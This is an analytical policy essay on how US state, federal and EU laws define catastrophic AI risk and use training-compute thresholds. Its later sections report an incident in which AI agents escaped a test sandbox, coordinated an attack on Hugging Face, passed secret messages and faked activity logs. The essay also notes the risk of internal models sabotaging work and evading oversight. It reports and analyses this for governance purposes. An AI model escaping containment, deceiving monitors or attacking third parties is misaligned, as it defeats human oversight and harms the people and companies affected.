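The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers the developer's framework, its transparency reports, its summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

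Under the California and New York laws, a company mostly decides how to interpret "catastrophic risk" when it writes its framework, and its interpretation may go unchallenged unless the state investigates. In Illinois, an auditor also has to interpret the term every year. For example, a framework might have no plan for a model that steals small sums from hundreds of thousands of people, because the company regards each theft as a separate incident. If the auditor thinks the thefts form a single incident, the omission may be a deviation worth reporting. Another auditor could interpret the term differently and approve the framework.

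The compute count will matter more too. An auditor can't check whether a framework covers all of a developer's frontier models without knowing which models qualify. A company might estimate one of its models at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and leave it out of the framework. The auditor may ask whether the company should have counted the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, which the statute doesn't specify. The European Commission's guidelines list what counts and allow a 30% error in estimates. No state has published anything comparable, so auditors may settle these questions in practice.

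An auditor under the Illinois Act examines the developer's compliance and doesn't have to test a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) therefore overstates the audits' scope by calling them "safety audits of frontier AI models". Each company sets its own threshold for when a capability is dangerous. An auditor can report that a company never set a threshold or ignored the one it set, but probably couldn't report a company for setting one too high, because the Act doesn't specify a maximum. The audit also doesn't cover dangers outside the Act's definition, such as large-scale political manipulation.

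The definition will also determine when a federal law can replace the Illinois one. The state's emergency management agency must designate federal laws or guidance that address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require equivalent incident reports and audits. A developer that complies with a designated federal law counts as complying with the Illinois Act. New York has a similar provision, but it covers only incident reporting, and the new office may choose not to use it.

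### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, might become such a law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same trigger as the states, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also keeps the thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and more than $1 billion in damage, the single-incident requirement and the three exclusions. It differs in what the model must do, which events count as incidents, and which developers have the heavier duties.

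| | Enacted state laws | H.R. 9925 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Assistance "that is not publicly available" with the same weapons or a cyber weapon |
| Stolen parameters or loss of control | An incident only if death or bodily injury results | An incident even if nobody is hurt |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
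| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |

The state definitions leave out cyberattacks that people closely supervise. The federal definition closes this large gap by adding cyber weapons. It would cover help in developing such a weapon if the attack could do damage on the required scale.

The phrase "not publicly available" is clumsy. If anyone can sign up for a chatbot, its help is publicly available in the ordinary sense, and read that way, the clause would miss the most widely used models. The drafters presumably meant help that people couldn't get elsewhere. The bill already excludes public information separately, so it could return to "expert-level" without losing much.

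The spending test addresses one criticism of the state laws. A startup that had spent $1.2 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under California's law. The reverse is true of a carmaker with huge revenue that had spent $300 million on AI. A startup with billions in funding and no revenue would avoid the heavier duties under both the bill and California's law.

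The federal harm definition would have greater legal consequences than those in state law. Very large developers would need licensed verification organizations to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also describes federal orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The definition could therefore determine whether a company may keep offering a model, as "critical harm" would have done under SB 1047 and New York's June text.

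An official in the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to aim for levels that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, and to take account of better algorithms, which are normally a reason to lower a compute threshold. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations became dangerous, the official could not lower the threshold to cover them, and Congress would have to amend the law.

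The federal bill might override the stronger state laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promotes it as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's summary says section 9 would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. If "new" means obligations that states enact after the federal law, New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audits could remain. If it means any obligations beyond the federal requirements, the bill would probably override both. Obernolte's aim of uniformity supports the second reading, but the first is the more natural meaning of "new".

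Either reading would make it hard for New York to bring back its distillation clause. A state law that extended catastrophic-risk duties to small distilled models after the federal law passed would almost certainly count as a new obligation. The Commerce Department also couldn't lower the 10^26 threshold to bring those models under the federal rules.

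## How well training compute identifies the models of concern

All five texts use training compute to select models, and the federal FRONTIER Act would too. A compute threshold works if it covers a manageable number of models, including the dangerous ones. Outsiders struggle to check either condition because developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

### How many models are above the thresholds

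The research organization Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It estimates that only two took more than 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the totals are almost certainly higher by now.

Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. OpenAI's o1, for example, is on the list because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough hardware for a run of that size. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but could be above it.

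When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the new model's scores. In tests on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. These estimates also can't be used to test how well compute predicts capability, because they assume that it does.

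Outsiders cannot easily settle whether GPT-4.5 exceeds the state threshold. Its benchmark scores suggest about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but if that estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it. Epoch AI has elsewhere used $200 million as a rough cost for the model's pre-training. At the $2 an hour used earlier for SB 1047, that would buy about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, also above the threshold.

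OpenAI presumably knows the answer, so the uncertainty matters less for compliance than for enforcement. A regulator that suspects a company of undercounting has little evidence until it sees the company's records. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies don't necessarily track their exact compute, so even those records may be incomplete.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 show the number of models above compute thresholds growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first project the world's total AI compute, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case. They assign 30% to 40% of it to training released models and divide that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by projecting the size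 of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of the run.

| Forecast | What it counts | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Models above 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | Models above 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | Notable models above 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | Notable models above 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
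| Kumar and Manning | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | Each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's come from its conservative and aggressive scenarios. The medians are fairly close. If the number of models above 10^26 grew steadily between Epoch AI's two figures, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

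Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of "notable" models, which leaves out many smaller ones, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. As frontier models use more compute, more of the models above a fixed threshold will be relatively small, and the forecasts will miss more of them. The forecasts could also be too high for the EU, since they include models that developers may offer only in China.

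Either way, a threshold meant for the most advanced models would cover well over a hundred. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the 10^25 figure, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, through cleaner data and better training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the number of years it takes to fall tenfold is

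t = ln 10 / ln g.

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a level of performance that once required 10^26 FLOP of training compute will require 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold each year, the same reduction takes about 1.3 years. The real rate is uncertain and probably differs between tasks.

The 10^26 figure dates from President Biden's order of October 2023. After three years at the threefold rate, a developer could use about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP now to match a model that would have taken 10^26 then. At the sixfold rate, 4.6 × 10^23 would be enough. The same threshold therefore now corresponds to a much more capable model than it did in 2023.

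The cost of training a model to a given capability falls even faster than the compute required, because computation also gets cheaper. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If the compute required falls threefold each year, a capability that costs $100 million today would need a tenth of the compute in 2.1 years, at half the price per unit, and would cost about $5 million.

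Legislators can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level where they expect danger to begin. Suppose models first become able to guide a novice through making a pathogen at 10^27 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would cover every such model for about 2.1 years at the threefold rate, but it would also cover many harmless models. Setting such a threshold requires knowing roughly where danger begins. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

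### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this changed around September 2024 with "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers found that more post-training could greatly improve these models, and that they could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance.

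Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training might produce an equally capable model. Similarly, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of post-training could now take 10^25 and 10^24, which would lower its total from just above the state threshold to just above the European one. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

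Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better at many useful tasks such as programming and search. Earlier GPT generations had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to keep up that pattern.

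If training GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, then GPT-5 also took fewer than 10^26, and a definition with a 10^26 threshold would have missed OpenAI's best model. The estimates are too imprecise to establish whether this happened. But a law that ranks models by compute would still place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, which is the better model.

Compute may still matter despite this episode. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice of a smaller model partly to competition, which left too little time to apply the new methods to a larger one. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain small. It cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

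This makes it important for a law to count post-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and repeated measurement would be a burden. They knew post-training could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, but wanted regulators to allow for this when choosing the threshold. Their advice made sense in 2024 but is now out of date. If a model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning, a regulator following their advice would count only half of the 1.2 × 10^26 total. The EU and the enacted state laws count both pre-training and post-training.

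### Compute at the time of use

People can also improve a finished model's results by letting it run longer or try more times. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a way into a computer system on each attempt. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. This works especially well for attackers, who can easily tell whether a break-in has succeeded.

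Training thresholds do not count inference compute, the computation used to run a model after it is trained. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing and emerging regimes and finds that none bases an obligation on inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues that any compute-based measure of performance should include both training and inference compute, since developers can substitute one for the other.

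A statutory threshold for the compute used to run a model would probably not work. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model uses 49 billion parameters on each token, so processing 100 million tokens takes about 10^19 operations. That is enough for a long simulated cyberattack, but only about a millionth of the compute used to pre-train the model. A threshold that low would also catch long but ordinary programming jobs. The developer also can't know before release how long customers will run the model. It would be better to test models with ample time and tools before deciding how dangerous they are, as Heim and Koessler also recommend, but that requires some other way to choose which models to test.

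### Distillation and open-weight models

The best recent evidence on how much compute a dangerous capability requires comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models from American companies.

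AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5. AISI now puts the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

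These models seem to have used surprisingly little training compute. DeepSeek's technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), gives more than 32 trillion pre-training tokens for V4-Pro. The usual formula puts its pre-training at

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

*GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations of training compute. GLM-5.2 has the same number of active parameters, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai hasn't disclosed its training data.

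These totals leave out post-training and any compute used to generate private synthetic data. V4-Pro would need only about 6% more compute to pass 10^25, so it may well be above the EU threshold. To reach 10^26, GLM-5.2 would have to have used as much compute as training on more than 400 trillion tokens, nearly 15 times GLM-5's figure. Both models are therefore probably well below the state threshold.

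The training compute of the matching Anthropic models isn't public. If they took more than 10^26 operations, better algorithms alone can't easily explain how the open models caught up. Matching them with a tenth of the compute after seven months would require training efficiency to improve about fiftyfold a year. Distillation could also have helped, since a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to rediscover what that model learned. Or the Anthropic models may have taken less compute than people assume.

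Distillation may have limits, though. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model from Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a record for open-weight models, but it was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The article suggests distillation as one reason for the gap. If so, a model can copy much of what a larger one does and still lack the hardest skills, and the worst dangers may still appear first in models from large training runs.

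AISI's results are also limited because the simulated networks had no active defenders. The tests covered only cyber skills, so they don't show whether open models are as close behind in biology.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) also describes ways around a threshold that don't involve copying a rival, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding a trained model into a larger one. The enacted state laws close some of these routes by also counting the original model's compute. This doesn't address distillation, which New York's deleted clause partly covered.

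### Specialized models

Epoch AI also looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing, and found none that developers had disclosed. If a model trained only on genetic or protein data became useful for designing a pathogen, its training compute would probably be far below every threshold discussed here.

The Biden order addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. None of the five texts includes it, and the EU and enacted state laws exclude narrow models anyway.

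Governor Newsom's veto message claimed that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the largest ones. AISI's results support part of this claim, because they show that models with modest training compute can have frontier-level cyber skills, at least after a few months. But V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and a wide range of abilities, so it is neither small nor specialized in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI's search shows only that specialized models use less compute, and a count can't establish whether any of them is dangerous.

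### The dispute over compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler, the best-known defenders of compute thresholds, and Hooker, the best-known critic, agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Heim and Koessler say that models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. These correlations are loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

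They still think training compute is the best first filter. A developer can easily estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Regulators and companies should examine models above the threshold more closely and use what they find to decide which safeguards each model needs. Duties based on a cruder measure should cost less to meet and be more provisional.

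*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, takes the same view and calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, is less favorable. It calls compute thresholds "at best" an initial filter and raises the concern that they will overwhelm evaluators with large but harmless models. The enacted state laws follow Heim and Koessler's principle fairly well, because they mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find.

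Hooker concludes that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that better data and training methods explain much of recent progress, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares parameter counts rather than training compute. A small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. Hooker also worked at the AI company Cohere, whose Command R is another of her examples of a smaller model beating a larger one, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes a similar argument to policymakers. Her affiliation doesn't make her wrong, and GPT-5 and the Chinese open models, which came later, support her main point much better than the examples she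 had in 2024.

Some of her other objections have weakened. She complained that no deployed model met the American threshold and few would meet the European one, and that the rules therefore addressed speculative future risks while ignoring present ones. Dozens of models have since passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. She also complained that governments hadn't specified how to count FLOP, which the European Commission has now done in detail, though the American states haven't.

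Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to circumvent has held up less well. They argued that using less compute with a given algorithm produces a weaker model. That is still true, but algorithms change. They expected any break in the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but a tenfold reduction in pre-training compute from one change in method is fairly abrupt. Cloud providers also can't verify much when a developer trains in its own data centers.

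Even so, the evidence is stronger against the 10^26 threshold than against compute as a measure. V4-Pro and GLM-5 were still very large training projects, beyond the means of nearly every company and university. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover both and still exclude the great majority of models. But it might not work for long, because Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*).

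The filter argument is also weaker for dangerous models below the threshold than for harmless models above it. Closer scrutiny can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, with only some work wasted, but nobody has to examine a dangerous model below it. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model. The states have no second route, so their threshold has to be more accurate than a mere filter would need to be.

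Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. The effect is probably small for most developers, who already save millions of dollars by training more efficiently, but it could matter for a company whose next model would be a few percent above the threshold.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures. A percentile would limit the number of covered models, but a developer couldn't calculate the threshold before training. The threshold would also depend on how many small models other people released. If the law covered the top 5% of 200 models, it would cover ten. If developers released another 200 small models, it would cover twenty, including ten more large models that hadn't changed.

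Tying the threshold to the largest training run avoids this problem, and Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year suggests a regulator could cope with the workload. But the size of the largest run is often a trade secret. And if the threshold were one-tenth of the largest run, and one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the law would no longer cover models below 10^27 FLOP, including any that could already help build a weapon.

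### Spending, reach and capability as triggers

A law could instead select developers by how much they spend on AI, since the final training run is a small part of what a leading developer does. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, the year OpenAI released a flagship model with less training compute than the one before. A spending test would have captured that growth, which a training compute test would have missed.

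If OpenAI spends $9 billion a year, it would meet the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending test in about six weeks. But the bill applies that test only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations. If spending replaced the compute threshold, a company couldn't fall outside the law by training more efficiently. The law could also cover all of that company's models, including small ones distilled from its flagship.

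Spending is easier to audit than capability because companies keep accounts, but a statute would have to specify whether salaries, data and an affiliate's chips count. Outsiders can also make rough checks. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), Epoch AI announced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running their models.

A spending trigger would do little about a company that spends little and distills someone else's model, and the next dangerous open model may be made this way. It would also cover a company that spends heavily but whose models are mediocre. It therefore works best for deciding who should examine their own models, which is close to Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute.

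Heim and Koessler point out that EU law already regulates online platforms by their reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users. But no one knows how many users a model will have until its developer releases it. And while reach is a suitable measure for harms such as political bias, it is almost useless for identifying models that pose a risk of catastrophic misuse, because one user may be enough to cause it.

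Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Heim and Koessler object that testing comes too late and costs too much to be the first filter. A fixed capability threshold would also cover more models every year, just as a fixed compute threshold does. A relative threshold needs a scale that outlasts any single test, because models soon score near the maximum on most benchmarks. The statistical method in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (December 2025) might help, because it combines many benchmarks into one scale.

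The objection that testing costs too much is weaker for open models than it was in 2024. Building a realistic test still takes experts a long time, but running it is cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A public body with a good set of tests could run them on every prominent open model within days of its release, whatever its training compute, but people would already have downloaded the dangerous models by the time the tests identified them.

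## The definitions applied to the same models and incidents

The table below applies each text's definitions to five hypothetical models. It assumes that all the laws are in force as written, including SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, and that 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, as in the earlier SB 1047 example. All five models are general-purpose. Models A to D are available in Europe and in the three states, while model E's developer never makes it available to anyone else.

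| Model | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open-weight, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, small firm | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| B: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, firm with $600 million in revenue | Presumed to have systemic risk | Covered | Covered | Frontier model, heavier duties |
| C: same model, firm with $40 million in revenue | Presumed to have systemic risk | Covered | Covered | Frontier model, lighter duties |
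| D: distilled from B by the same firm, $8 million in computing | Probably below the presumption, but open to designation | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| E: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, used only inside its developer | Depends on what the developer uses it for | Covered | Covered | Frontier model; internal-use duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |

### The open model and the identical pair

Only the EU AI Act covers model A. Its training compute is three times the EU threshold but less than a third of the state threshold, and its cost of about $34 million is far below SB 1047's threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so the small firm must notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risks. It can try to rebut the presumption, though less easily than a firm whose model is just above 10^25.

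If A turns out to be nearly as good at hacking as the best closed models, as some Chinese open-weight models are, its developer would still have no duties under the state laws. If A turns out to be mediocre, the EU rules burden a small firm for little benefit until the Commission accepts the firm's arguments.

B and C are the same model, so they are equally dangerous. The EU AI Act, SB 1047 and the June RAISE text treat them alike. Under the enacted state laws, only B's developer has to assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the results.

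Training B or C takes about 112 million chip-hours. If the rental price fell below 89 cents an hour, training would cost less than $100 million, and neither SB 1047 nor the June RAISE text would cover the model.

### The distilled model

Under the June RAISE text, D is a frontier model if its capabilities are similar to those of its parent, B. D meets the other conditions, since B passes both the compute and cost tests and D's own computing cost more than $5 million. Willkie (2025) summarizes the clause roughly as those other conditions, without the similarity requirement.

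At $2 per chip-hour, $8 million buys about 7.1 × 10^24 operations, which is below every compute threshold. If chips cost less than about $1.42 an hour, the same budget would buy more than the EU threshold of 10^25. D would also pass that threshold if its developer had a one-trillion-parameter parent model generate about 1.4 trillion tokens of private training text, because the Commission also counts that computation.

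If D's compute stays below 10^25, the Commission can still designate it. The enacted state laws have no such provision, even if D is almost as capable as B.

### The model that never leaves its developer

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes dangers from models like E. Researchers often test versions that lack the usual safeguards, and a malicious employee or an intruder could misuse those versions. A model that helps build its successor could also sabotage the work by altering results or hiding inconvenient ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares an escape during testing to a new airplane crashing on bystanders during a test flight.

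The EU's model rules apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, which normally means supplying it to others in the course of business. The Commission also counts in-house use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

E's classification therefore depends on how it is used. It is outside the rules if researchers only run experiments on it, but it is covered if the company uses it to screen job applicants in Paris, because that affects people's rights.

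The hardest case is a model that writes software for a chatbot sold in Europe. Its developer could argue that the model isn't essential because human programmers would otherwise do the work. That would be hard to believe if the model wrote most of the company's code.

Recital 97 of the Act excludes other purely internal uses, but states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Read alone, that statement would cover E even if the company used it only to summarize meetings. But the recital also excludes models that a developer uses solely for research, development or prototyping before release, and a recital can't override the Act's articles.

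The state definitions of a frontier model don't mention the market, so E qualifies once its training compute passes 10^26. Its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty applies only when the developer gives the model to third parties. If the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million, its published framework must still explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* specifically includes the risk that a model will get around oversight, and requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house.

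The developer must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state. In California, it submits them through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page and can set its own reasonable schedule. In New York, the standard schedule is every three months, and the state office must agree to any other. Both states exempt this information from public-records requests, so the public might never learn that E exists.

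These duties depend heavily on how thoroughly the company examines its own model. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has a reason to skip or weaken risk assessments if the law requires it to report the results but sets no minimum standard for the assessments. The state laws require a large developer to have an assessment process and follow it, so it cannot skip the work entirely, but it decides how demanding the process is.

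SB 1047 would have gone further, because its ban on unreasonable risk applied to a developer's own use of a model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. The June RAISE text had a similar ban. Under either text, E's developer could have tested a model that posed an unreasonable risk but couldn't have used it to write the company's software.

### The Hugging Face break-in

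In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills and had turned off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to attack another company.

Mission Local, citing a late-August review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. According to a Reuters report listed in the AI Incident Database, the attack also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

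| Text | Would OpenAI have to report it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, with the same definition in New York and Illinois | Arguable; California officials said no | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI and the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| SB 1047 and the June RAISE text | Probably | Whether unrequested autonomous behavior showed a greater risk of critical harm |
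| H.R. 9925, the federal bill | Probably | Whether OpenAI lost control; no injury needed |
| EU AI Act | Arguable; the Commission is investigating | Whether the research exemption applies and one of four listed harms followed |

SB 53 was the only one of the state laws in force at the time. It applies only if at least one of the models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and participants in the public debate have largely taken for granted that one did.

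The break-in fits two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control. It didn't cause harm on the required scale, since Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited and note that there was no physical injury. But catastrophic risk concerns what could happen, so a model can pose one without having caused a disaster. If similar agents could do over a billion dollars' damage to a hospital network or a bank, a large developer should treat the break-in as evidence of catastrophic risk when it next assesses its models.

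Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, so they don't apply to the break-in. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Arnold and Llerena think this requires harm above the full statutory threshold, which the break-in didn't cause. Hugging Face's losses might qualify under the looser reading discussed earlier, which doesn't require harm on that scale.

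That leaves deception of the developer, which Arnold and Llerena thought possible in July, although they noted that public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding about faked logs makes the case much stronger, especially if OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so, as Arnold and Llerena point out, deception that the test wasn't meant to produce can still count. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

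The last condition is the hardest to meet, since the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute doesn't specify what the increase is measured against. A developer that had already rated its model's hacking ability as dangerous could argue that the break-in only confirmed its assessment. Companies would then have less to report if they already expected more danger. It would make more sense to compare the risk with what people would have believed if the agents had stayed in their test environment.

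At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR published its review about two weeks later, so Snow couldn't have taken its findings into account. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Attorney General Rob Bonta has separately announced an investigation.

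Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and he is probably right about the reporting requirement. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a similar list of incidents in the June RAISE text, including a frontier model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" and critical failure of technical controls. Neither required deception or injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in showed an increased risk of critical harm, but it would have had fewer other arguments.

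It is less clear that either text would have prevented the attack. Both would have required safeguards, but a developer may not realize that a test environment is insecure until a model escapes from it. METR's review can't establish whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, because the reviewers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

### "Serious incident" under EU law

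The EU reporting duty doesn't depend on catastrophic risk. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
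- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of systemic-risk models must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports, and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

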